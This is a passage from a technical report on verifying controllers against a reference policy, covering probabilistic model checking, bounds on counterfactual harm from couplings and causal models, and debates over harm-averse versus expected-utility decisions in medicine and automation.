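The unfolding can be expensive. With m targets, there are 2^m possible records of which ones the run has reached, so the unfolded MDP can be up to 2^m times as large as the original. For the cart's four targets that means a factor of at most 16. In general, Gerlach and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard and that exponential time is enough to solve it. It takes only polynomial time in three common cases:

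- the number of different targets stays below a fixed limit;
- a run that reaches a target stays there for good;
- every probability has its own scheduler.

The problem gets harder if schedulers can use neither memory nor randomness. Deciding whether two probabilities can be equal is then NP-complete. Gerlach and colleagues prove this by reduction from the problem of finding a path through a graph that visits every point exactly once. In their MDP, each move along the graph succeeds with probability ½, so the probability of finishing depends only on the number of moves. A scheduler without memory or randomness can't finish if it returns to a point, because it would repeat the same loop forever, so it achieves the required probability only if it visits every point once. A scheduler with memory and randomness can get the same probability by mixing a short route with a long one, without finding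 such a path.

The 2026 paper by Gerlach and colleagues extends the method to several comparisons at once. A verifier needs this to find out whether a single environment could make both pedestrians and drivers worse off on average, because both comparisons must use the same scheduler. Two separate checks are enough to show that neither group is worse off on average in any environment.

The same paper adds comparisons of how likely events are to keep happening forever. One example is a ring of computers that pass tokens to their neighbours until only one token is left, which should then keep circulating. If a faulty computer never passes a token on, the ring still ends up with one token, so it meets the usual requirement. A comparison reveals the fault, because the faulty computer keeps the token forever while its neighbour eventually stops holding one.

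### How fast the comparisons run

Gerlach and colleagues tested their 2025 algorithm against two more general tools on a laptop, with a time limit of one hour. HyperProb translates HyperPCTL formulas into constraints for a solver, and HyperPAYNT repeatedly splits the set of possible schedulers into smaller sets. Both tools handle only schedulers without memory or randomness.

| Problem | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
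|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | 25 | under 1 second | 310 seconds | over 1 hour |
| Encryption timing, short key | 423 | under 1 second | under 1 second | 3,055 seconds |
| Order of two program threads | 60,012 | under 1 second | 1,076 seconds | out of memory |
| Encryption timing, longer key | 1,425,379 | 490 seconds | over 1 hour | out of memory |
| Robot and janitor | 7,979,603 | 48 seconds | over 1 hour | not supported |

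In the last problem, a robot follows a fixed route across a grid while a janitor moves about and may block its way. The claim is that the robot's chance of arriving is practically the same whatever the janitor does. Independent schedulers are right for this claim because it must hold for every pair of janitor behaviors.

Running time depends on a model's structure as well as its size. A version of von Neumann's trick with about 359,000 states exceeded the time limit because expected rewards converge slowly in models with many loops. In the encryption problems, by contrast, building the model took almost all the time. The tool normally approximates expected rewards and tracks the possible error. If the threshold falls within that error, the algorithm returns "inconclusive", and the verifier can then calculate the rewards exactly.

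The speed comparison is slightly imperfect because the tools sometimes solve different problems. In seven of the test problems, the claim was that a robot in a maze has at least as good a chance of reaching the goal from one starting position as from another, however it behaves. The algorithm of Gerlach and colleagues found the claim false in all seven mazes, but it was true in four of them when schedulers couldn't use memory or randomness. A robot with memory can head for the goal from one position and wander about from the other, which refutes the claim.

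If the two starting positions were a controller and a reference, a refutation of this kind might only show that the controller does worse in heavy traffic than the reference does in light traffic. The tool can return the schedulers behind a counterexample, so the verifier can check whether they give both runs the same environment. If they don't, the next step is to build the product and run the check again.

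## Can the probability that a controller makes someone worse off be computed?

A verifier can compare two policies' average costs by calculating each average and subtracting. The probability that the controller makes someone worse off is harder to find, because it depends on how the same run would have ended under each policy, and a run can be observed under only one of them. In the earlier drug example, half of the patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug. These rates don't show how many of the patients who die on a drug would have lived without it.

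### What separate rates can prove

The missing information is a coupling, a joint distribution for two random runs. *Coupling Proofs are Probabilistic Product Programs* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a distribution over pairs in which the first members, taken alone, follow one run's distribution and the second members follow the other's. For a drug, a coupling gives how many patients would survive either way, how many only with the drug, how many only without it, and how many would die either way.

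Several couplings fit the second drug's survival rates:

- The drug kills only patients who would have died anyway. It then harms nobody.
- The allergy that makes the drug deadly has nothing to do with the disease. Half of the 20% who die on the drug would have lived, so it harms 10%. This is the model that Richens and colleagues use.
- A strong immune system beats the disease but also causes the allergy. Everyone who dies on the drug would have lived, so it harms 20%.

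No coupling can give more than 20%, because only 20% die on the drug. In general, let p₁ be the probability of a good outcome with the controller and p₀ the probability with the reference. Everyone who is worse off has a good outcome with the reference and a bad one with the controller, so their share can't exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. If good outcomes are rarer with the controller, the difference must consist of people who lost one. Therefore

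max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ probability of being worse off ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

This gives a range from 0 to 0.2 for both drugs. In the model of Richens and colleagues, the true values are 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second. According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), Gadbury and colleagues first derived these limits in 2004. The limits are sharp, meaning that some coupling achieves each end of the range, so nobody can narrow it without more information.

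A larger trial doesn't help, because it only measures p₀ and p₁ more precisely. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes it as a common misunderstanding that a randomised trial can determine the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from website testing. If half of users click with the old design and half with the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users stop clicking and the other half start.

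For the cart, a run counts as worse if its total cost is higher with the controller than with coasting. Somebody is hurt on 3.8% of runs with the controller and on 10% with coasting. If somebody would be hurt under both policies, the cost is 3 with the controller and 10 with coasting, so a run is worse only if somebody is hurt with the controller and nobody would have been hurt with coasting. This table shows four couplings that fit the two rates.

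| How injuries in the two runs are related | Injury under both | Only with controller (worse) | Only with coasting | Under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide as often as possible | 0.038 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.9 |
| They follow the cart's equations | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.882 |
| They are independent | 0.0038 | 0.0342 | 0.0962 | 0.8658 |
| They never coincide | 0 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0.862 |

The rates alone show only that the probability of a worse run is between 0 and 0.038. Using the cart's equations, we can calculate that it is 0.018, which is the probability of a false alarm with a vehicle close behind.

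Coasting never hurts the driver behind, so whenever the controller hurts that driver, it leaves them worse off than coasting would. The probability of this is exactly 0.038 under every coupling. Kallus proves that the rates determine the probability of harm only if, wherever the two policies differ, the outcome of at least one of them is certain.

### Using more of the record

The range narrows if the logs record something about the circumstances of each run. The verifier calculates the limits separately for each kind of run, then averages them, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the logs record whether a vehicle was close behind, and one was in a fifth of the runs. In those runs, the controller hurts somebody 19% of the time and coasting does so 10% of the time, so the controller must do worse than coasting in at least 9% of them. In the other runs the controller hurts nobody,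 so they add nothing to the lower limit, which is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 across all runs.

| What the logs record | Lowest probability of a worse run | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 0 | 0.038 |
| Injuries and whether a vehicle was behind | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Injuries and whether a person stepped out | 0.018 | 0.018 |

If the logs record whether each person stepped out, the verifier can compute the probability exactly, because coasting hits everyone who steps out and hurts nobody otherwise. The verifier doesn't need the cart's equations, but does need to know that the cart has no influence on whether people step out. The pedestrian who steps off the kerb because the cart slows down violates this condition. The runs with each policy must also be comparable. If a warehouse switches the brake off only on quiet days, the logs have to record how busy each day was.

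Kallus extends the limits to outcomes with more than two values. When the outcome is a cost, the verifier picks a threshold and compares how often each policy exceeds it. If 30% of runs cost more than 5 with the controller and 12% do with the reference, at least 18% of runs must cost more with the controller than with the reference. The verifier gets the best lower limit by trying every threshold and taking the largest difference.

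Data can't prove harm when a policy gives each recorded group whichever of two options has the better average outcome in that group. Kallus shows that the lower limit on the probability of harm is then always zero, so it is always possible that nobody would have done better with the other option. The upper limit is usually above zero, so the data usually can't rule out harm either.

### Every product contains a coupling

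A product system that runs the controller and the reference side by side must generate chance events for both, and how it does so is called a coupling. If each side draws its own random numbers, the coupling is independent. The product then gives 3.42% as the share of the cart's runs that are worse, nearly twice the true figure. For each drug, it gives a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is right for the second drug, whose allergy is unrelated to the disease, but wrong for the first, which harms nobody.

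The logics for comparing probabilities treat chance events in the two runs as independent. Ábrahám and colleagues evaluate a formula on a product in which every copy of the model makes its own random moves, and Dimitrova and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the choices that separate schedulers make. This assumption doesn't affect a comparison of the two policies' injury rates, because each policy's rate is the same under every coupling. But a formula for the probability that the controller's run has an injury and the reference's doesn't would return 0.0342 for the cart. That number depends on the independence assumption, which doesn't appear in the formula.

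Couplings have a different role in proofs about programs. Barthe and colleagues use them to prove, for example, that two random walks with different starting points end up with nearly the same distribution. The proof can use any convenient coupling, because the conclusion is about each walk's own distribution. By finding one coupling in which the controller's cost is never higher than the reference's, a verifier can likewise show that the controller is no more likely to exceed any given cost. But this doesn't prove that nobody is worse off. Such a coupling exists between the second drug and no treatment, yet 10% of all patients would die on the drug but live untreated.

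The technique can be used to calculate the probability of harm once somebody has specified the right coupling. Older versions of the logic prove only that a suitable coupling exists. Barthe and colleagues extend the logic to build the coupling as a program that simulates both runs and draws their random samples in matched pairs. Standard tools can then calculate probabilities in that program. For the cart, both runs should have the same pedestrian, the same vehicle behind and the same sensor noise, which gives a probability of 0.018.

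This probability is easy to compute in a simulator because, as Richens and colleagues point out, the random factors are known and counterfactual outcomes can be measured directly. A tester runs the controller, then resets the simulator with the same random numbers and runs the reference. Reusing the random seed may not be enough. If braking makes the program draw one extra number, every later number shifts by one place, and a number that determined whether a pedestrian appeared may now set the sensor noise. Each random factor therefore needs its own stream of random numbers. Even then, the result is only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about what stays the same between the two runs.

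### Many causal models for one MDP

In a sequence of decisions, every step has its own missing coupling. To write an MDP as a structural causal model, Lally and colleagues use the equation

next state = f(current state, action, U),

where U is a background variable with a new, independent value at each step. Once U has a value, f gives a definite next state for every state and action. Each value of U therefore amounts to a complete plan for that step, like the earlier pedestrian's plan.

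The pedestrian had four possible plans. An MDP with three states and two actions has 3⁶ = 729 possible plans, and one with ten states and two actions has 10²⁰. A causal model assigns a probability to each plan. For each state and action, the MDP fixes only the total probability of the plans that lead to each next state. Many different assignments usually match these totals, and they can give different probabilities for what would have happened on a particular run.

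Most researchers have avoided the problem by picking one causal model, usually the Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. It determines the next state as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each possible next state from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the logarithm of that state's probability.
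3. Choose the state with the highest sum.

To find out what another action would have led to, we keep the random numbers that fit the record and substitute the other action's probabilities. The model has counterfactual stability, the property that the earlier figure of 0.2 for the pedestrian at the kerb relies on. Monotonicity is an older assumption for two outcomes, and *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020) describes stability as its counterpart for several outcomes.

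This choice of model can hide harm completely. In the Gumbel-max model, a patient who would survive untreated has a higher sum for survival than for death when both have probability 0.5. The second drug raises the probability of survival to 0.8 and lowers that of death to 0.2, so the sum for survival rises, the sum for death falls, and the patient still survives. The model therefore gives the second drug a harm of zero, although the true figure is 10%. Oberst and Sontag prove that, in this model with two outcomes, an option that is better on average never turns a good outcome into a bad one.

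The model is a poor choice for certifying that a policy is harmless, though it was not used for that. With two outcomes, it always gives the lowest probability of harm that fits the outcome rates. A verifier that applied it to whether anybody is hurt on a run of the cart would report that braking never makes a run worse than coasting.

### Bounds that cover all the models

Lally and colleagues calculate the range of answers across all causal models that fit the MDP. Let p be the probability of the recorded outcome under the recorded action, and q the probability of some outcome under another action. If the two actions have no possible outcomes in common, the probability that the other action would have led to that outcome on this run lies between

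max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p).

The reasoning is the same as for the survival rates. Plans with total probability p fit the record, and plans with total probability q lead to the outcome of interest. The plans that do both have total probability at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. Dividing that total by p gives the probability of the outcome for a run with this record.

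When the actions share possible outcomes, the same formula holds if the verifier makes no further assumptions. For a patient who died on the second drug, p is 0.2 and q, the probability of surviving untreated, is 0.5. The formula gives a range from 0 to 1, so the verifier learns nothing from these rates about whether this patient would have lived untreated.

To avoid such wide ranges, Lally and colleagues normally add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under the second, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under another action, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. Their example is a model in which state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.6 and to state 0 with probability 0.4. The recorded run started in state 0, from which it could have reached state 2 but didn't. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless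 raises the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65. Counterfactual monotonicity rules out this increase, and the two assumptions together give exactly 0.6, whereas without them the range is from 0 to 1.

The assumptions give a harm verifier very different results. Stability implies that the patient who died on the second drug would also have died untreated, so the harm is zero, as in the Gumbel-max model. Counterfactual monotonicity alone would allow that patient up to a 0.5 probability of surviving untreated, so the harm could be as high as 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This range covers the true values for both drugs, but the bound would still be wrong if the immune system that beats the disease also caused the allergy. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption when an expert thinks it doesn't apply.

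Older exact methods solve an optimisation problem whose size grows exponentially with that of the MDP. Lally and colleagues prove that each state and action can be treated separately and that the separate solutions always combine into one causal model, so a short formula replaces the optimisation. In their tests, this method was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

They also measured the average width of the ranges in simulated tasks.

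| Task | No assumptions | Stability only | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, moves usually succeed | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Grid, moves often fail | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |

The amount of chance in the task matters much more here than the assumptions. Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions don't exclude too many causal models. But the averages leave out every outcome with an upper limit of zero, and stability works by setting upper limits to zero. In the drug example, stability narrows the range between 0 and 1 to the single point 0, which an average calculated this way would omit. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that stability is a harmless assumption.

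### From one step to a whole run

The ranges for all the steps of a recorded run form an interval counterfactual MDP, a model in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. A verifier could use this model to calculate, for each recorded run in which the controller hurt somebody, the highest probability that nobody would have been hurt under the reference. Averaging these values over all recorded runs, with zero for runs without an injury, gives an upper limit on the share of runs that the controller made worse.

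Wide ranges compound over successive steps, so this limit may be close to the plain injury rate. The model also draws a new, independent value of the background variables U every day, but a patient who is allergic to a drug today will still be allergic tomorrow. Unless the state includes the allergy, even the widest range may not contain the true value.

Lally and colleagues used the interval models to find policies with the highest guaranteed reward across all compatible causal models. In the sepsis task, their policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. Their policies were bound to score higher because they maximise worst-case value, but the size of the gap shows how much the choice of causal model can matter.

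Testing a model's predictions of averages doesn't reveal this dependence. The Gumbel-max model did well when Lally and colleagues used recorded runs of one policy to predict the average reward of another. But any causal model that fits the MDP gives the right average over enough runs, even if it is wrong about which individuals gain and lose, so accurate predictions of averages are not evidence that a model measures harm correctly.

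These methods assume that the MDP's probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* later extended them to probabilities estimated from data. The method puts a confidence interval around each transition probability, then finds bounds on the counterfactual probabilities across every MDP within those intervals and every causal model that fits such an MDP. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

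All the upper limits are tight, meaning that some permitted model reaches each one. The lower limits are tight too, except in some cases where the actions share possible outcomes and stability doesn't force the answer to zero. In those cases the formula can give a lower limit that is still valid but lower than necessary, and so less informative. Calculating the tight value changed at most 4.4% of transitions in the experiments. The method takes as given which transitions are possible, and it uses the same two assumptions, because without them the ranges tend to be loose or run from 0 to 1.

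One experiment distinguishes not knowing the probabilities from not knowing the causes. In its grid task, the evaluated policy had a true average reward of 333.

| Recorded runs used to learn the MDP | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

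A hundred times more data removes most of the avoidable width, but a width of 138 remains even when the MDP is known perfectly. Reducing it further requires knowing the causes or making an assumption about them.

### Estimating harm under an assumption

Some researchers make an assumption about the coupling and estimate the harm rate from data. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) is an early example. It studies software that helps people classify images by giving them a short list of labels, called a prediction set, from which they must choose. The list improves accuracy on average, but it does harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of it. The paper's method keeps the rate of such cases below a chosen level.

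They consider two assumptions about people who receive a list that contains the right label:

- Counterfactual monotonicity, in a different sense from that of Lally and colleagues, says that shortening the list never turns a particular person's right answer into a wrong one. The list then does harm exactly when it omits the right label and the person would have been right alone. Data on people working alone are enough to count these cases, but nobody can test the assumption, because it compares two answers by the same person to the same question.
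- Interventional monotonicity says only that shortening the list doesn't lower the proportion of right answers. An experiment can test this. It gives a range for the harm instead of a single value. The lower limit is the rate just described, and the upper limit adds every case in which the list contains the right label but the person would have been wrong alone.

The upper limit can be far too high because it includes people's ordinary mistakes. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the upper and lower limits is often large.

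The method controls harm by adjusting the length of the lists, using a set of examples with known answers. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the number of harmful cases plus one, divided by the number of examples plus one, must not exceed the target. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the lists may harm at most 49 of them. The expected harm on a new example is then at most 5%.

They tested this on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, which people working alone classified correctly about 77% of the time. Every system that restricted people's choices did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a harm target of 1%. Data from 2,751 people who had used such restricted lists of labels showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm. Although real people gave the answers, the harm figures still depend on the untestable assumption.

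*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, takes a similar approach to sequences of treatments. In their earlier four-patient example, the harm rates of one half (for a total outcome of 30) and one quarter (for 29) are exact because the example lists each patient's outcome under both treatments. With real patients, Li and colleagues need a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one.

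They mainly use a Gaussian copula, which has a single parameter, the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. If the new treatment has average outcome r₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the reference has r₀ and σ₀, the harm rate is

Φ((r₀ − r₁)/σ), with σ² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula follows from the fact that the difference between the two outcomes is itself normally distributed, and harm means that this difference is negative.

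No data can determine ρ, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Suppose the new treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1.

| Correlation ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 24.0% |
| −1 | 30.9% |

Li and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change, which is sensible but doesn't cover every possibility. For the same two distributions, the sharp upper limit from Kallus's formula is about 62%, twice the highest value in the table. A coupling can reach this limit if most people are slightly worse off and a minority are much better off, which no Gaussian copula allows.

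In a test of the method on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, a policy trained only for good outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. Adding a penalty for harm lowered the score to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8.1% when the correlation ρ was 0, and to 5.25 and 11.3% when ρ was 1. But the estimated harm of the policy trained without a penalty is the same for every ρ, although the formula makes it depend on ρ. The experiment therefore seems to vary ρ in training but not in measuring harm, so it doesn't show how uncertain the harm rates are.

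The harm rate also compares outcomes at a single step. If a treatment makes a patient worse this month but better for the rest of the year, it counts as harmful this month. If it helps now but does damage later, that damage may not count, because each later comparison starts from the state the patient has reached by then.

### What a verifier can certify

A verifier can certify an upper limit that holds for every coupling. For the cart, at most 3.8% of runs are worse in total than they would have been with coasting. Calculating the limit requires only the injury rates, with an allowance for sampling error if they are estimated from data. Richens and colleagues note that a decision-maker can safely use such a limit in place of the true harm. If the decision-maker accepts only actions whose benefit is at least a fixed multiple of the limit, the benefit of each accepted action is also at least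 that multiple of its true harm.

However, using the upper limit also rules out harmless options. Both drugs have an upper limit of 20%, so a hospital that allows a harm rate of at most 15% would have to refuse both, including the one that harms nobody.

The alternative is to certify a value for a stated causal model, such as "1.8% of runs are worse, if these equations describe the cart". That is reasonable for the cart, where engineers can inspect the alarm and the brake and check that the same noise would have occurred anyway. It is much harder to justify for a patient's allergies or a pedestrian's temperament. The certificate has to include the equations, or at least the coupling, because another model with the same injury rates could give any figure from 0 to 3.8%.

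## Should a controller be judged by individual harm or by average outcomes?

A verifier can compare two policies' expected costs without knowing how each run under one policy would have gone under the other. Measuring individual harm requires that knowledge, which data alone usually can't provide. Researchers disagree about whether individual harm is worth measuring given this difficulty. Most of their debate is about medicine, where "first, do no harm" is an old maxim.

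### Needless harm

Someone who maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm if expected benefit rises by slightly more. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. They call λ the harm aversion. Since the gain in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm, an action then beats the reference only if

expected benefit > (1 + λ) × expected harm.

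Harm and benefit count equally at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 each unit of harm must be offset by more than two units of benefit.

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if it does needless harm, meaning that another available action has less expected harm and at least as high an expected utility. The two drugs have the same 80% recovery rate, but only the second kills patients who would have lived untreated, so it is strictly harmful. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead to a strictly harmful action. This can't happen when λ is above zero, because the less harmful alternative would score higher.

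They prove that no objective based only on actual outcomes has this guarantee. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The objective may depend on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, but not on what another action would have led to.
- At least two actions are available besides the reference action.
- For any two of these actions, the best outcome under either one is better for the person than the worst outcome under the other.

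Every such objective becomes strictly harmful under some change in the probabilities of outcomes, even if the makers retrain the controller under the new conditions. For expected utility, such a change exists whenever the controller has at least one action available besides the reference.

The theorem doesn't imply that such a change is likely. Suppose the warehouse cart's maker minimises expected cost, and the reference is coasting. If people stepped out on only 0.63% of runs, braking at every alarm and coasting would both have an expected cost of about 0.063. The maker could choose either, but braking would be strictly harmful because it would hurt drivers who would have been safe behind a coasting cart. This example relies on a coincidence, because an action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action ties with it exactly. A more realistic worry is a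 near-tie, in which a lot of harm brings a very small gain.

### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Richens and colleagues found a near-tie of this kind in a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and harm means being worse off than with no dose. The average effect is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Around these doses, increasing the dose hardly changes the average effect but sharply increases harm. A lower dose can halve the expected harm with a 0.2% loss of effect, or cut it by 90% with a 2% loss.

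These percentages don't show how much harm the most effective dose does in absolute terms. They also depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random error would be the same at every dose, which ordinary trials can't check.

Penalising variation in outcomes, a common form of risk aversion, avoids the need for counterfactuals. In this model it also lowers the dose, because outcomes vary more at higher doses. But if conditions change so that untreated patients' symptoms vary widely and the drug makes them more uniform, the penalty favours a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect. The penalty can therefore fail even when the doses aren't tied on average outcomes.

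Another example from Richens and colleagues shows the difference between the two kinds of aversion more clearly. Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. The reference is to leave the investment alone. The last column subtracts 0.004 times the variance from the expected return.

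| Action | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm | Risk-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Multiply by 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 158 | −14,000 |
| Clever trade | 110 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 51 | 80 |

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which penalises variance in the return, cancels the investment instead of making a trade that would leave Alice better off than the reference whatever the market did. Richens and colleagues show that no weight on the variance makes this assistant choose the trade, because the penalty also covers market swings that the assistant didn't cause.

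A harm-averse assistant never cancels. It makes the trade if λ is above about 12, but below that it still multiplies the investment by 20, so harm aversion doesn't guarantee caution unless λ is large.

### Maximising the number of recoveries

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call decisions based on individual harm "dangerously misguided". Let p₁ be the probability that a patient recovers with treatment and p₀ the probability without it, given everything the doctor knows about the patient. The two sides' rules are:

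- **Average outcomes:** treat if p₁ > p₀.
- **Weighted harm:** treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm).

Benefit means that the patient would recover only with treatment, and harm means that they would recover only without it. As with the two drugs, p₁ − p₀ = P(benefit) − P(harm), so the second rule is to treat if p₁ − p₀ > λ × P(harm). Beckers and colleagues point out that the two rules are identical when λ = 0.

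Dawid and Senn's main ethical argument is that the first rule leads to as many recoveries as the available information allows. Whenever the second rule leads to a different decision, fewer people recover.

On the other side, Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, want to learn how individuals would respond with and without treatment. They combine a randomised trial with records of patients who chose for themselves whether to be treated. According to Beckers and colleagues, Mueller and Pearl never state an explicit rule but seem to suggest the weighted one.

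In one of their examples, which Dawid and Senn analyse, 49% of men in a trial recover with a drug and 21% without it. The trial alone is consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 21%. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% recover both among those who take it and among those who don't. These records determine the harm rate:

- Men who choose the drug and recover make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The trial shows that only 49% can recover on the drug, so men who would refuse it never recover on it.
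- Men who refuse the drug and recover make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. Only 21% can recover without it, so men who would choose it never recover without it.

The drug therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, the weighted rule withholds the drug, because 49% is less than 3 × 21% = 63%. Without the drug, only 21% of men recover, compared with 49% with it, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to regard withholding it as ethical.

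Doctors can do better than treating everyone or nobody by asking each man what he wants and following his choice. Then 70% recover and the drug harms nobody. Dawid and Senn conclude that it is better to observe a fact like the patient's preference than to use it to estimate harm rates. For a controller, the equivalent is to use a better sensor.

They also doubt that trials and records can be combined like this, because the people in them may differ. They cite an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which patients on the same drug had different outcomes in each part.

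In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue that "do no harm" need not refer to individual counterfactuals. Medical ethics also forbids imposing risks and holds doctors to a standard of due care. If two treatments have the same average outcome, a doctor may meet this standard with either, although some patients would have done better on the other. They therefore offer a second definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it has lower expected utility than no treatment, given the patient's relevant features.

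They also question the extra weight on harm. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient who would die without it, but the weighted rule values the first decision more. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) maintain in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a later reply to Mueller and Pearl, that both kinds of analysis lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

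### When does harm deserve extra weight?

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use Russian roulette to show how putting extra weight on harm can lead to a bad choice. One game kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. Suppose the outcomes are independent and harm counts double. Switching to the safer game has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving someone who would have died, and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing someone who would have lived. Twice 5/42 is more than 6/42, so someone following the weighted rule would choose the more dangerous game.

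Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of the people a judge releases without bail are not rearrested before trial, compared with 6/7 of those required to pay bail. Bail then prevents the rearrest of about 14% of people but causes the rearrest of about 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about harm that the state causes than about harm that it fails to prevent.

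The two cases seem to differ in whether one option is a natural reference. Release is what happens if the state doesn't intervene, but the more dangerous game isn't a default in this way. It therefore makes most sense to give extra weight to a controller's harms if people have some claim to what the reference policy would have given them.

Koch and colleagues also note that separate outcome rates for each option are guaranteed to determine a measure's average only if the measure is a sum of terms that each depend on one option's outcome. With two options, every such measure leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility. A verifier that compares one controller with one reference therefore can't generally use outcome rates alone to give harm extra weight.

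The decision is still clear for some values of λ. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%, harm is at most 0.21, so treatment passes the weighted rule whenever λ is below 0.28/0.21, or about 1.3. Further assumptions can raise this limit. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study models in which chance remains even after every cause is known. If no hidden factor affects recovery in such a model, the outcomes with and without treatment are independent. The harm is then 0.21 × 0.51, or about 0.107, and treatment passes for λ up to about 2.6.

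### Can comparisons of harm run in a circle?

Comparisons that only count how many people gain and lose can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, as in the earlier tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud. The ranges below cover every way of pairing patients' outcomes.

| Switch | Patients better off | Patients worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
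| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Strong antibiotics make a patient worse off only if a latent infection becomes extensively drug-resistant. Half the patients on strong antibiotics end up with a resistant infection, but up to a sixth of all patients could have this infection and still be better off, because they would have died untreated. So the share who are worse off, shown in the first row, is between 1/3 and 1/2.

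Better causal knowledge wouldn't break the circle, because it appears under every pairing.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer expected utility, but its ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the outcomes, as their own alternatives show.

| Utilities, from death to full cure | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
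| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three scales put the outcomes in the same order, yet the last two rank the treatments in opposite ways.

Koch and colleagues answer that the circle comes from treating one choice among three treatments as three separate choices. If a single formula scores all three together, the scores are numbers, so they can't form a circle. For example, suppose a patient's outcomes under the three treatments are independent, and we score each treatment by the average number of the other two it beats. The scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. But this ranking depends on which options are available. Without weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics rank first, beating no treatment by 0.58 to 0.42.

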